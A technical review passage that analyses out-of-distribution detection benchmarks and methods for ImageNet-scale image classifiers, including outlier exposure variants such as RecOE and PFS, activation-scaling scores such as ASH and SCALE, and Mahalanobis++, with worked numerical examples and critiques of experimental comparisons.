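The additional ID images come from three sets. ImageNet-C contains images with 15 kinds of corruption, each at five levels of severity, and Zhang and colleagues drew 10,000 images evenly across the 75 combinations. ImageNet-R shows 200 of the classes in other styles. ImageNet-V2 contains newly collected photographs of all 1,000 classes.

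Most methods lost more than 10 points of near-OOD AUROC on ImageNet-1K. MSP's AUROC fell from 76.02 to 60.79 percent on near-OOD images and from 85.23 to 72.32 percent on far-OOD images. MOS had the smallest near-OOD loss, from 72.85 to 66.17 percent. Zhang and colleagues suggest this is because MOS divides the classes into broad groups. A drawing of a dog may be easier to recognise as an animal than as a particular breed.

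Detectors handle the changed images worse than these averages suggest. About half of the ID images in the full-spectrum test have changed in appearance, so the full AUROC is roughly the average of the AUROCs on ordinary and changed ID images. MSP falls from 76 to 61 percent overall, so its AUROC on the changed images alone must be about $2 \times 61 - 76 = 46$ percent. This is slightly worse than chance, meaning that MSP gives a changed picture of a known class a lower confidence score than a picture of a new class slightly more than half the time.

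Data augmentation, which trains a classifier on altered copies of its ID images, helped somewhat with near-OOD images but did not clearly help with far-OOD images. AugMix, which blends several altered copies with the original, raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC by 2.35 points. It raised the near-OOD AUROC of SHE, which compares an image's features with a stored pattern for each class, by 8.45 points to 69.66 percent, the best near-OOD result in the full-spectrum test.

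Zhang and colleagues argue that rejecting changed images would waste any ability the classifier has to handle them. The classifier often gets these images wrong, which weakens the argument. Its accuracy fell from 76.18 percent in the standard test to 54.35 percent in the full-spectrum test, which implies that it classified only about a third of the changed images correctly. A system that rejected most of them would therefore avoid many mistakes. The full-spectrum test is a good measure of whether a detector responds to new classes, but is less good at measuring whether its warnings are useful.

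### Dataset style or new classes

One objection to these test sets is that a detector may respond to an unfamiliar style of picture instead of a new class.

*ImageNet-OOD* (2023) gives direct evidence for this objection. It compares images of new classes with changed images of known classes, grouped by how much they visually resemble ImageNet-1K. Detectors could not flag a large share of the new classes without also flagging a large share of the changed images. Newer methods seemed more sensitive to style than MSP was. Energy, ViM and ReAct, which limits unusually large activations, detected the restyled images of ImageNet-R better than images of new classes at a similar visual distance from ImageNet-1K.

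In one example, energy, ViM and ReAct all scored a picture of a known class as more familiar than 99 percent of the new-class images. After a modest change in the picture's appearance, that figure fell to 83.7 percent for energy and about 61 percent for ViM and ReAct, although the classifier's prediction stayed the same.

This objection applies less to SSB-hard, an OpenOOD test set whose images come from the same larger ImageNet collection as ImageNet-1K and so should differ little from the ID images in style. However, SSB-hard is heavily contaminated with known classes. NINCO's images are clean, but 35 of its 64 classes come from Species and most of the others come from food, household or web collections, so style may still help a detector.

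The full-spectrum test also penalises detectors that rely on style, because they reject many of the changed ID images. However, it only penalises sensitivity to the changes it includes. A detector could learn to ignore blur and drawings but still recognise the typical composition of an iNaturalist photograph.

A test set that is both clean and close to ImageNet in style would answer the objection more directly. *ImageNet-OOD* introduces a dataset of 31,807 manually selected images from 637 classes, meant to isolate the effect of new classes. It is more than five times as large as NINCO and has about ten times as many classes. *Revisiting Logit Distributions for Reliable Out-of-Distribution Detection* describes both datasets as tests for ImageNet-1K classifiers.

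The same paper describes ImageNet-10, which imitates the classes of CIFAR-10 with high-resolution photographs, and ImageNet-20, which has 20 similar classes for use as difficult outliers. The two sets could help separate the effects of image size and number of classes, since ImageNet-10 has large images but only ten classes. If a method does well on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet-10 but fails on ImageNet-1K, image size alone is unlikely to be the reason.

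## Outlier exposure with ImageNet-1K as the training set

For ImageNet-1K, it is hard to find auxiliary outliers that share no class with the ID images or the test outliers. The obvious source of other classes, the full ImageNet collection, already supplies the test outliers in SSB-hard. Zhang and colleagues left outlier-trained methods out of OpenOOD's ImageNet-1K benchmark for this reason, and because no such method had yet shown success on ImageNet-1K.

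### A smaller test with 200 classes

On ImageNet-200, the other 800 classes of ImageNet-1K serve as auxiliary outliers. Zhang and colleagues trained a ResNet-18 three times with each method, on ImageNet-200 and on CIFAR. The table compares the AUROC of outlier exposure with that of an ordinary classifier scored by MSP.

| ID dataset | Near-OOD, ordinary | Near-OOD, outlier exposure | Far-OOD, ordinary | Far-OOD, outlier exposure |
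|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 88.03% | 94.82% | 90.73% | 96.00% |
| CIFAR-100 | 80.27% | 88.30% | 77.76% | 81.41% |
| ImageNet-200 | 83.34% | 84.84% | 90.13% | 89.02% |

The near-OOD gain on ImageNet-200 was only 1.5 points, but it is unlikely to be chance because the standard deviation between runs was below 0.2. With this gain, outlier exposure beat every post-hoc method in the benchmark on near-OOD images, but it did worse than the ordinary classifier on far-OOD images. RegMixup, a form of data augmentation that blends pairs of ID images, raised MSP's near-OOD AUROC by 0.8 points and far-OOD AUROC by 0.7 points without outliers.

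The source of the outliers may explain why the gains were so much larger on CIFAR. The auxiliary outliers for CIFAR are shrunken ImageNet photographs, and so are the images in Tiny ImageNet, one of the two near-OOD test sets. A network can learn how such photographs differ from CIFAR images and use those differences to detect Tiny ImageNet images, even though their classes are new. On ImageNet-200, the ID images and the auxiliary outliers come from the same collection, so the network has to learn which classes are known. This seems to help slightly with detecting other new classes but not with textures or plants.

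The number of classes is probably not the main obstacle in this test. Hendrycks and colleagues got good results with outlier exposure on Tiny ImageNet, which also has 200 classes, using outliers from the much broader ImageNet-22K. Differences in cropping may have helped, though.

### Outliers from Places and YFCC15M

Wang and colleagues applied outlier exposure to a ResNet-50 with all 1,000 ImageNet classes. The auxiliary outliers came from either Places, a collection of scenes, or YFCC15M, a set of 15 million web photographs. The test outliers came from the Semantic Shift Benchmark, which has an easy and a hard set of new classes for each ID dataset. Besides ImageNet, the benchmark covers three fine-grained datasets of bird species, car models and aircraft models, each with its own classifier. The table shows AUROC with the maximum logit as the score, averaged over five runs.

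| Auxiliary outliers | ImageNet, easy | ImageNet, hard | Six fine-grained sets | All eight sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 80.28% | 75.05% | 86.18% | 84.05% |
| Places | 82.42% | 75.58% | 81.71% | 81.03% |
| YFCC15M | 79.37% | 72.55% | 73.61% | 74.20% |

The last two columns are averages of the individual results. Wang and colleagues report overall averages of 80.81 percent for Places and 71.12 percent for YFCC15M, but these do not match their columns.

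Most of the overall decline comes from the bird, car and aircraft datasets. On ImageNet itself, outlier exposure had little effect. Outlier exposure with Places raised the average of the easy and hard sets by 1.3 points, while YFCC15M lowered it by 1.7. With energy as the score, Places raised the average by 2.2 points and YFCC15M raised it by 0.6.

Test outliers that actually belong to known classes could hide part of any benefit. If 41.6 percent of the hard set is mislabelled in this way, as in Bitterwolf and colleagues' SSB-hard sample, and those images look like ordinary ID images, the 0.5-point gain with Places corresponds to a still small gain of about 0.9 points on the genuine outliers.

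Wang and colleagues also tested how well the networks detect covariate shift, using the corrupted images of ImageNet-C and the restyled ones of ImageNet-R. The average AUROC fell from 77.32 percent without outliers to 71.15 percent with Places and 73.07 percent with YFCC15M. They treat this drop as worse performance, but it is an improvement under OpenOOD's definition, by which a detector should accept changed images of known classes.

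Accepting changed images is useful only if the classifier can still label them correctly. *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* found that outlier exposure reduced a ResNet-18's accuracy under covariate shift by more than 10 percent. Wang and colleagues' own measure, outlier-aware accuracy, counts a decision as correct if the system accepts an image and classifies it correctly, or flags an OOD image that it would have misclassified. Its average over thresholds, with MSP as the score, was 0.661 without outliers and 0.623 with outliers from YFCC15M.

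### The overlap explanation

On CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues used the 300K Random Images dataset as auxiliary outliers, and the average AUROC over six test sets rose from 94.38 to 98.58 percent. They attribute this improvement to a chance resemblance between the random images and the test outliers. They argue that auxiliary images reflecting the range of possible outliers are much harder to find for ImageNet-1K.

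To test the idea, they measured how far each test set lies from the auxiliary images in the network's features. One of their measures averages the distance from each test outlier to its nearest auxiliary images,

$$D = \frac{1}{nm}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{j=1}^{m} d\big(z_i, a_{ij}\big),$$

where $z_i$ is the feature vector of test outlier $i$, scaled to length 1, and $a_{i1}, \dots, a_{im}$ are the feature vectors of its $m$ nearest auxiliary images. The other measure, based on the maximum mean discrepancy, compares the two sets as whole distributions. By both measures, detection got worse as the distance increased.

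This correlation leaves out the distance to the ID images. Suppose two test sets both have an average distance of 0.3 from the auxiliary outliers, but one is 0.8 from the nearest ID images and the other only 0.2. The formula gives both the same value, although the second set should be much harder to detect, because the ideal solution for outlier exposure depends on whether an image is more typical of the outliers or of the ID data.

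Wang and colleagues also looked up the training images nearest to individual test outliers. For the small-image tests, these neighbours were auxiliary outliers, while for the large-scale tests they often were not. But two of the large-scale sets were ImageNet-C and ImageNet-R, and a corrupted ImageNet photograph should be nearest to ImageNet photographs whatever the auxiliary collection. They also used networks trained with outlier exposure for the lookup. Such networks tend to place any outlier they detect near the auxiliary ones, so closeness could be a result of successful detection as well as a cause.

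### Changing one thing at a time

Some of Wang and colleagues' other experiments provide a more direct test because they change only the auxiliary outliers or only the ID dataset. The next table shows the average AUROC of CIFAR-10 networks with the maximum logit as the score. The last column covers four open-set tests, in which the new classes come from the same dataset as the known classes or from a closely related dataset.

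| Auxiliary outliers | Images from other datasets | New classes from similar datasets |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94.38% | 90.32% |
| 300K Random Images | 98.58% | 93.63% |
| YFCC15M | 97.55% | 88.63% |

On CIFAR-10, YFCC15M improved the detection of images from other datasets about three quarters as much as the random images did, but it worsened the detection of new classes from similar datasets. The ImageNet tests in the Semantic Shift Benchmark are of this second kind, since their outliers come from the larger ImageNet collection. This makes YFCC15M's failure to help on ImageNet less surprising, and the type of test may matter as much as its scale.

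The random images and CIFAR-10 both come from 80 Million Tiny Images, so a network that learns to separate them cannot rely on differences in image processing and has to use content. This supports a narrower version of the overlap explanation, in which auxiliary outliers are most useful when they share the style of the ID images but not their subject.

But overlap between auxiliary and test images cannot be the whole explanation. When Wang and colleagues replaced CIFAR-10 with CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and kept the same random images and six test sets, the benefit disappeared, with an average AUROC of 79.75 percent without outliers and 79.64 percent with them. Detection of house numbers improved from 85.21 to 94.32 percent, while detection of resized LSUN scenes fell from 81.63 to 73.22 percent. The larger and more varied set of known classes must have made the difference, even though CIFAR-100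 is far smaller than ImageNet.

Training details also affect the results. With the original outlier exposure settings, Wang and colleagues' CIFAR-10 network averaged 87.99 percent on the same tests, more than ten points below their main result. Replacing the random images with YFCC15M lowered the score by only one point. The CIFAR-100 result may also depend on their settings, since Zhang and colleagues found a clear benefit on CIFAR-100 with different outliers.

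Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned CLIP, a model pretrained on images and captions, with YFCC15M as outliers and each of more than 20 datasets in turn as the ID data. They found no clear relation between detection performance and the ID dataset's distance from YFCC15M. They suggest that the fine-tuning damaged CLIP's features, because CLIP had learned from the same 15 million images. This is plausible, so the experiment neither confirms nor refutes the overlap explanation.

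The failures may also be due to known classes among the auxiliary outliers. On the easy aircraft set, AUROC was 90.65 percent without outliers, 88.38 percent with Places and 74.20 percent with YFCC15M. YFCC15M is a huge collection of web photographs, so it presumably contains more aircraft than Places, a collection of scenes. That should make it closer to the test outliers, which are unfamiliar aircraft models, but it probably also contains many of the known models, and the outlier loss trains the classifier to be unsure about them.

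Some contamination of the outlier set seems tolerable on ImageNet, since Wang and colleagues got a small gain with Places as the outliers even though many of its images show ImageNet-1K classes.

### Moving outliers into unused dimensions

Several newer methods act on the network's features instead of only on its predictions. *Pursuing Feature Separation based on Neural Collapse for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2024) builds on neural collapse, in which a well-trained classifier's features for all images in a class point in almost the same direction as that class's weights in the last layer. The features of ID images therefore lie close to a subspace with about as many dimensions as there are classes.

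Wu and colleagues found that ordinary outlier exposure already changes the features, although its loss applies only to the predictions. With CIFAR-10 as the ID dataset, it moved the features of house-number images away from those of the ID images and closer to each other. But the house-number features stayed in almost the same subspace as the ID features, leaving the other dimensions unused.

Their method, PFS, pushes outliers into those other dimensions. If $z$ is the feature vector of an outlier and $w_k$ the weight vector of class $k$, both scaled to length 1, the separation loss is

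$$L_{\text{sep}} = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}|z^\top w_k|.$$

This term is zero when the outlier's features are at right angles to the weights of every class. PFS adds it to the usual outlier exposure loss, along with a term that pulls the features of each ID image towards the weights of its own class. The PFS familiarity score is the top probability plus the average of $|z^\top w_k|$ over the classes. On CIFAR-100, PFS had an average FPR95 of 29.58 percent, 8.19 points lower than outlier exposure.

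The method needs spare feature dimensions. A ResNet-50 has 2,048 features, which leaves about 1,000 dimensions free with 1,000 classes. A ResNet-18 has only 512, so the weight vectors of 1,000 classes would normally span the whole space.

A simple calculation suggests why PFS might help less on ImageNet even when there is room. Under complete neural collapse, an ID image's features have a cosine of 1 with the weights of their own class and $-1/(K-1)$ with those of each other class. The average absolute cosine is then

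$$\frac{1}{K}\left(1 + (K-1)\cdot\frac{1}{K-1}\right) = \frac{2}{K},$$

which is 0.2 for ten classes but only 0.002 for 1,000. The second part of the score can therefore add almost nothing to the top probability on ImageNet. The separation loss is equally small for an outlier that points exactly at one class, so with the same weight it has little influence on training. Real networks collapse only partly, which makes the numbers less extreme.

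In *Let OOD Feature Exploring Vast Predefined Classifiers*, Xia and colleagues (2026) introduce VPC, which uses a set of reference directions fixed before training instead of the classifier's own weights. It scores an image by how strongly its features respond to those directions. They argue that earlier methods mostly put the features of ID images and outliers at right angles and make predictions on outliers uniform, without controlling the geometry of the features any further. GReg instead penalises the gradient of the score, so that training also accounts for how the score behaves around each image.

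### How RecOE works

Shen and colleagues learn two feature subspaces, one that describes ID images well and one that describes the auxiliary outliers. They call the method RecOE because the score depends on how well each subspace reconstructs an image's features.

For a ResNet-50, each subspace has 512 of the 2,048 dimensions. Let $U_{\text{in}}$ and $U_{\text{aux}}$ be matrices whose columns are the perpendicular unit vectors that span the two subspaces. RecOE scales an image's features to length 1, subtracts the average for the subspace in question, and projects the result onto that subspace. The squared length of whatever remains outside is the reconstruction error:

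$$E_j(x) = \big\|\hat{z}_j - U_j U_j^\top \hat{z}_j\big\|^2, \qquad j \in \{\text{in}, \text{aux}\}.$$

The OOD score is the difference

$$S(x) = E_{\text{in}}(x) - E_{\text{aux}}(x),$$

with the sign reversed from Shen and colleagues' version so that higher scores mean less familiar images.

Suppose the feature space has three dimensions, both averages are zero, the ID subspace is the first axis, and the outlier subspace is the second.

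| Centred features | $E_{\text{in}}$ | $E_{\text{aux}}$ | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0.9, 0.1, 0.2), like an ID image | 0.05 | 0.85 | −0.80 |
| (0.2, 0.9, 0.1), like an auxiliary outlier | 0.82 | 0.05 | 0.77 |
| (0.1, 0.1, 0.9), like neither | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.00 |

The third image fits the ID subspace as badly as the second, but its score is much lower because it also fits the outlier subspace badly. Comparing the two errors can therefore make outliers that resemble the auxiliary ones easier to detect and others harder to detect.

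Training combines the ordinary classification loss with three terms for the subspaces. The first reduces $E_{\text{in}}$ on ID images and $E_{\text{aux}}$ on outliers. The second adds a penalty when $E_{\text{aux}}$ is below a margin $m$ for an ID image, or when $E_{\text{in}}$ is below $m$ for an outlier. The third penalises directions shared by the two subspaces. On CIFAR-10, removing the first term raised FPR95 from 4.36 to 14.89 percent, removing the second raised it to 29.19 percent, and removing the third had little effect.

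For one image, the first two terms add up to

$$E_{\text{in}} + \max(0,\, m - E_{\text{aux}}) \;\text{ if ID}, \qquad E_{\text{aux}} + \max(0,\, m - E_{\text{in}}) \;\text{ if an outlier}.$$

Shen and colleagues give a margin of 5 for ImageNet. A reconstruction error cannot exceed 4, because the scaled features have length 1 and the average that RecOE subtracts has length at most 1. The maximum is therefore never zero, and the two expressions simplify to $5 + S(x)$ for an ID image and $5 - S(x)$ for an outlier. So on ImageNet, RecOE trains its detection score directly, lowering it on ID images and raising it on outliers.

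This makes RecOE a discriminator that shares features with the classifier and separates ID images from auxiliary outliers. It has no term that pushes predictions towards the uniform distribution, and its score does not use the classifier's confidence. Such a discriminator can be excellent when the test outliers resemble the auxiliary ones, but its performance depends heavily on the choice of auxiliary outliers.

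### Results on ImageNet-1K

Shen and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-50 for four epochs, using outliers from ImageNet-21K-P, a cleaned version of the full ImageNet collection. They tested it on the four datasets in the MOS suite. Their CIFAR-10 experiment used a Wide ResNet, with Tiny ImageNet as the outliers and five test sets. Both experiments treat ID images as the positive class when computing FPR95. Accuracy is the share of ID test images that the ImageNet network classifies correctly.

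| Method | CIFAR-10 FPR95 | ImageNet-1K FPR95 | ImageNet-1K AUROC | ImageNet-1K accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MSP, no outliers | 52.21% | 75.23% | 76.67% | 68.72% |
| Mahalanobis++, no outliers | 19.56% | 49.54% | 88.14% | 68.72% |
| Outlier exposure | 13.76% | 61.94% | 81.58% | 75.90% |
| MixOE | 13.57% | 70.12% | 78.85% | 76.18% |
| DivOE | 11.66% | 60.12% | 81.96% | 75.73% |
| GReg | 12.69% | 64.11% | 83.42% | 73.02% |
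| PFS | 8.95% | 60.19% | 83.27% | 76.35% |
| VPC | 15.12% | 56.50% | 84.70% | 76.11% |
| RecOE | 4.36% | 36.32% | 91.06% | 75.69% |

Outlier exposure cut FPR95 by 74 percent on CIFAR-10 and by 18 percent on ImageNet-1K. Some of the CIFAR-10 reduction comes from easy test sets. With outlier exposure, the detector accepted as in-distribution none of the images from iSUN and resized LSUN, two collections of shrunken scene photographs, and only 1 percent of cropped LSUN photographs. Zhang and colleagues exclude resized LSUN from OpenOOD because its obvious artefacts make detection trivial. On the remaining two sets, Textures and Places365, outlier exposure cut the average FPR95 from 60.0 to 33.3 percent, a 44 percent reduction.

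The methods that refine outlier exposure mostly added little on ImageNet-1K. DivOE, which alters the outliers to make them harder, and PFS were each less than two points better than plain outlier exposure. Energy training, POEM and MixOE were all worse than it. Mahalanobis++, which normalises the features before computing the Mahalanobis score and uses no outliers, had a lower average FPR95 than every method trained with outliers except RecOE, which was 13 points lower than Mahalanobis++.

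That average hides large differences between the test sets. The next table gives the ID-positive FPR95 on each.

| Method | iNaturalist | SUN | Places | Textures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mahalanobis++ | 50.15% | 66.23% | 76.08% | 5.71% |
| PFS | 44.25% | 64.07% | 72.24% | 60.21% |
| VPC | 43.50% | 60.20% | 66.30% | 56.00% |
| RecOE | 7.85% | 30.67% | 51.69% | 55.08% |

RecOE was far better on plants and scenes but accepted more than half of the textures, almost ten times as many as Mahalanobis++. This fits the three-dimensional example, because close-up patterns may resemble neither the objects in ImageNet-1K nor those in ImageNet-21K-P. VPC's results were obtained with five epochs of fine-tuning and come from its original paper, which gives no standard deviations. Shen and colleagues ran the other methods themselves.

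### Different starting points

The comparison with post-hoc methods is less fair than it looks in the table. Shen and colleagues ran MSP and Mahalanobis++ on a network that classifies 68.72 percent of ID images correctly, whereas the fine-tuned networks reach between 73 and 76 percent. The ResNet-50 in OpenOOD, which also uses standard PyTorch weights, reaches 76.18 percent. Shen and colleagues might preprocess images differently from OpenOOD, which would explain the gap between their networks, and fine-tuning could then recover the lost accuracy.

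The weak network appears to hurt some post-hoc methods badly. In Shen and colleagues' experiment, ASH had an average AUROC of 77.03 percent, hardly better than MSP's 76.67 percent. In OpenOOD, ASH reached 95.74 percent on far-OOD images, compared with 85.23 percent for MSP. The test sets differ, but both include iNaturalist and Textures.

Shen and colleagues do not report results for a network fine-tuned for the same four epochs on ID images alone. Without this control, we can't tell how much of the fall from 75.23 to 61.94 percent came from the outliers and how much from extra training that raised accuracy by seven points. The same problem affects comparisons between any outlier-trained method in the table and MSP or Mahalanobis++. It does not affect the comparison between RecOE and ordinary outlier exposure, because both used the same outliers and number of epochs and reached almost the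 same accuracy. RecOE leads that comparison by 25.6 points, far more than its standard deviation of 2.04.

A version of RecOE with a frozen network gives a better comparison with post-hoc methods. It learns only the two subspaces, so accuracy stays at 68.72 percent. Its FPR95 was 46.78 percent, compared with 49.54 percent for Mahalanobis++ and 48.60 percent for a kernel PCA method that also measures reconstruction error but uses no outliers. RecOE and Mahalanobis++ had nearly the same AUROC, at 88.18 and 88.14 percent.

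Even this small advantage in FPR95 may be partly due to chance. In another variant, Shen and colleagues froze everything except the subspaces and the classifier's last layer, and FPR95 fell to 44.97 percent. But the last layer does not affect RecOE's score, or the training of the subspaces when the rest of the network is frozen. Unless the two experiments differed in some other way, the 1.8-point gap between them reflects random variation between runs.

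Most of RecOE's advantage on ImageNet-1K therefore comes from changing the network's features, which lowered FPR95 from 46.78 to 36.32 percent. This drop combines two effects, since the features were trained to separate the outliers and classification accuracy also recovered. Running Mahalanobis++ on a network fine-tuned only on ID images would help distinguish the two effects.

The evidence for a separate outlier subspace is also weaker than the evidence for RecOE as a whole. A variant trained and tested with only the ID subspace had an FPR95 of 38.18 percent, less than one standard deviation above that of the full method. Shen and colleagues do not say whether this variant still used outliers to increase the ID subspace's errors. If it did not, the auxiliary images would account for very little of RecOE's ImageNet result.

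### Classes that overlap

Using ImageNet-21K-P as the outlier set creates the problem that kept outlier-trained methods out of OpenOOD. The full ImageNet collection contains the 1,000 known classes, and Shen and colleagues don't describe removing them from the outliers. If the known classes stayed in, about a tenth of the outlier images would show them. An ideal classifier would still be confident about clear ID images with this much overlap, so the harm is probably limited.

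Overlap with the test sets could instead make the results look too good. Huang and Li chose their 110 plant species because they were missing from ImageNet-1K, but the full collection has many other plant classes. It also has classes for landscapes and buildings, which appear in SUN and Places. RecOE may therefore have trained on the same kinds of plants and scenes that it later had to detect, which OpenOOD's rules forbid.

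However, the other methods trained on the same outliers and still accepted more than 40 percent of the plants, so overlap alone cannot explain RecOE's 7.85 percent. A direct discriminator may make better use of familiar outliers than a loss on the predictions. If so, removing the overlapping classes would hurt RecOE the most.

RecOE's FPR95 of 51.69 percent on Places deserves particular caution because it is below the 56.5 percent calculated earlier for a perfect detector on this contaminated set. RecOE must have rejected many photographs that contain a known object, perhaps because it recognised them as scenes.

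Shen and colleagues report separate near-OOD and far-OOD results, with RecOE 22 points ahead of VPC on the near sets. But their near-OOD average combines SUN and Places, so they did not test RecOE on SSB-hard and NINCO, the near-OOD sets that OpenOOD treats as hardest. SSB-hard would not be a fair test for this network anyway, because its classes come from the same larger collection as the auxiliary outliers. NINCO would be more suitable if its classes were first removed from ImageNet-21K-P.

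Their experiment with 100 known ImageNet classes avoids part of the problem, since its outliers come from 800 other ImageNet-1K classes and it uses the same four test sets. RecOE's FPR95 was 63.57 percent, compared with 36.32 percent for all 1,000 classes and the broader outliers, even though detection might be expected to be easier with a tenth as many known classes. Its lead over ordinary outlier exposure also shrank from 25.6 to 5.6 points. Having fewer ID training images may have contributed, but the most likely reason is that the 800 outlier classes, mostly animals and objects, cover far fewer of the plants and scenes in the tests than ImageNet-21K-P does.

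## The best results on ImageNet-scale tests

RecOE needs a large collection of outlier photographs and several epochs of fine-tuning, but many of the strongest detectors on ImageNet-1K use neither. Some compute a score from an ordinary ResNet-50 trained only on ImageNet-1K. Others start from larger networks pretrained on far more images, and vision-language models also use text. A single ranking would reflect differences in the networks and their training data more than differences in the scores, so it is better to compare methods within each group.

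### Reshaping the activations of a ResNet-50

A ResNet-50 computes an image's logits from 2,048 non-negative activations. ReAct, ASH and SCALE change these activations, compute new logits from them, and usually use the energy of the new logits as the out-of-distribution score. The model can still use the original logits to predict the class, so classification accuracy need not fall.

Sun, Guo and Li observed that unfamiliar images tend to produce a few unusually large activations. Their method, ReAct, therefore clips each activation $a_j$ to $\min(a_j, c)$, with the limit $c$ chosen from the activations of ID images.

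ASH, by Djurisic and colleagues, prunes the activations, setting all but the largest ones in each image to zero. One version, ASH-S, then multiplies the remaining activations by $e^r$. *AdaSCALE* (2025) gives the formula for the scaling factor as

$$r = \frac{\sum_j a_j}{\sum_{a_j > P_p} a_j},$$

where $P_p$ is the $p$-th percentile of the image's activations. SCALE uses the same factor but does not prune, so it multiplies every activation by $e^r$.

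Suppose images A and B have five activations each, and an image's logit is the sum of its activations. Both logits are 8, but B's activations are more concentrated. ReAct is based on the assumption that unfamiliar images have this pattern. Here, ReAct clips activations at 3, while ASH-S and SCALE compute $r$ from the two largest activations.

| Method | Image A | Logit | Image B | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
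| None | (4, 2, 1, 1, 0) | 8 | (6, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 8 |
| ReAct | (3, 2, 1, 1, 0) | 7 | (3, 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0) | 5 |
| ASH-S | (15.2, 7.6, 0, 0, 0) | 22.8 | (18.8, 3.1, 0, 0, 0) | 22.0 |
| SCALE | (15.2, 7.6, 3.8, 3.8, 0) | 30.3 | (18.8, 3.1, 1.6, 1.6, 0) | 25.1 |

All three methods make A look more familiar than B. $r$ is 8/6 for A and 8/7 for B, so an image with more evenly spread activations gets a larger boost. Pruning counteracts this because it removes 2 from A's logit and only 1 from B's. SCALE avoids this by keeping the small activations.

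For the OpenOOD v1.5 benchmark, Zhang and colleagues tested these methods on a ResNet-50 from PyTorch's torchvision library. The code example on OpenOOD's website, *A standardized benchmark for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023), loads the library's first set of ImageNet weights, IMAGENET1K_V1. The benchmark tunes each method on validation outliers held out from OpenImage-O. The table shows AUROC.

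| Score | Near-OOD | Far-OOD |
|---|---|---|
| MSP | 76.02% | 85.23% |
| ReAct | 77.38% | 93.67% |
| ASH | 78.17% | 95.74% |
| ASH, network trained with AugMix | 82.16% | 96.05% |

ASH raised far-OOD AUROC by more than 10 points but near-OOD AUROC by only 2. Zhang and colleagues suggest that near-OOD detection has improved more slowly partly because researchers mostly designed and tested their methods on far-OOD images. Training with AugMix added another 4 points to ASH's near-OOD result.

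### Why the network matters

Zhang and colleagues found that ASH and ReAct performed much worse with two transformers, ViT-B/16 and Swin-T, than with the ResNet-50, even though both transformers classify ImageNet images more accurately.

A score's results can depend as much on a network's weights as on its architecture. *Mahalanobis++* (Müller and Hein, 2025) compared 16 scores on 44 ImageNet networks, using the five OpenOOD test sets and the ID-positive FPR95. One ResNet-50 was trained with supervised contrastive learning, which pulls together the features of images in the same class. On this network, ASH had an average FPR95 of 40.6 percent, the lowest of all the scores. On another ResNet-50 with a higher accuracy (80.9 percent), ASH had an FPR95 of 80.3 percent, and ReAct had one of 99.4 percent, which is worse than a random detector's.

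Across all 44 networks, ASH averaged 90.7 percent and MSP 52.7 percent. Retuning ASH for each network might improve its result, but it would require suitable validation outliers each time, which would remove much of the convenience of post-hoc detection.

### Newer scaling methods

ASH and SCALE use the same percentile for every image, while AdaSCALE chooses one for each image. *DAVIS* (2026) explains that a small change to an image's pixels shifts the largest activations more for OOD images than for ID images. AdaSCALE measures this shift and uses a higher percentile, and therefore a larger scaling factor, for images that appear to be ID. In the example, computing $r$ for image A from only its largest activation would raise $r$ from 1.33 to 2 and $e^r$ from 3.8 to 7.4.

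AdaSCALE's performance also depends on the network. With a ResNet-50 on ImageNet, its FPR95 was 4.52 points lower than that of the method in *DAVIS*. With a Swin-B transformer pretrained on ImageNet, its FPR95 was 46.24 percent, compared with 31.66 percent for the method in *DAVIS* combined with a nearest-neighbour score. These comparisons use AdaSCALE's restricted set of datasets, so the figures are not directly comparable with the OpenOOD averages.

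*Catalyst* (2026) computes a scaling factor from simple statistics of the penultimate layer, such as the mean or standard deviation. With CIFAR-100 as the ID dataset and Places365 as the outliers, the factors for the two datasets overlapped heavily, so they probably work better as a supplement to another score. In one ImageNet experiment, the method combined with ReAct had an average FPR95 of 24.26 percent on the MOS suite, well below RecOE's 36.32 percent on the same four test sets, although the two methods used different trained networks.

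Some recent papers test scaling methods on more architectures. *Ranked Activation Shift for Post-Hoc Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) adds ViT-B/16 and Swin-T to the standard OpenOOD networks, and *Anti-coherence Regularized Absolute Scaling for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses ten ImageNet networks. Testing on several networks is better than testing on a single ResNet-50, since a method can succeed on one network because of a peculiarity in its weights.

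### Distances in the features of large networks

The Mahalanobis score measures how far an image's features lie from those of the known classes, taking into account how much the features normally vary in each direction. If $\phi(x)$ is the feature vector of image $x$, $\mu_c$ the average feature vector of class $c$ and $\Sigma$ a covariance matrix shared by all classes, the score is

$$S(x) = \min_c\; (\phi(x)-\mu_c)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(x)-\mu_c).$$

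The class averages and the covariance matrix come from the ID training images. The method has no settings to tune, so it needs no validation outliers.

A single covariance matrix is appropriate if the features of every class follow a normal distribution with the same spread. Müller and Hein found that many networks violate this assumption badly. The length of the feature vector varied widely within and between classes, and images with short feature vectors got low OOD scores regardless of their content.

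They showed the effect on SwinV2-B, a transformer pretrained on ImageNet-21K, by changing only the length of the feature vectors for the NINCO outliers. With the original lengths, the detector accepted 58.2 percent of the outliers. Doubling the lengths reduced this to zero, and halving them raised it to 100 percent. The detector even accepted vectors of length zero, which contain no information about the image.

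Suppose a class has mean features (6, 0), with variance 9 in the first direction and 1 in the second. An ID image at (11, 1) has a squared Mahalanobis distance of $25/9 + 1 \approx 3.8$. An OOD image at (3, 1.5) has a squared distance of $9/9 + 2.25 = 3.25$, so by this measure it is closer to the class. But the angle between an image's features and the class mean is 5 degrees for the ID image and 27 degrees for the OOD image.

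Mahalanobis++ uses only the direction, by scaling every feature vector to length 1:

$$\hat\phi(x) = \frac{\phi(x)}{\|\phi(x)\|}.$$

The new version of the Mahalanobis score computes the class averages and the covariance matrix from the scaled training features, and scores the scaled features of each test image. For SwinV2-B, this reduced FPR95 on NINCO from 58.2 to 31.3 percent. It also spread the mistakes on ID images more evenly across the classes. At the 95 percent threshold, the ordinary score wrongly rejected images from 634 of the 1,000 known classes, and the new version from 728.

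Scaling also fixes a failure on simple artificial images. Plain and noisy images often produce short feature vectors, which explains why the Mahalanobis score classifies many of them as in-distribution. On three networks, the original score failed 5, 10 and 14 of the 17 unit tests that Bitterwolf and colleagues designed, while Mahalanobis++ passed all of them.

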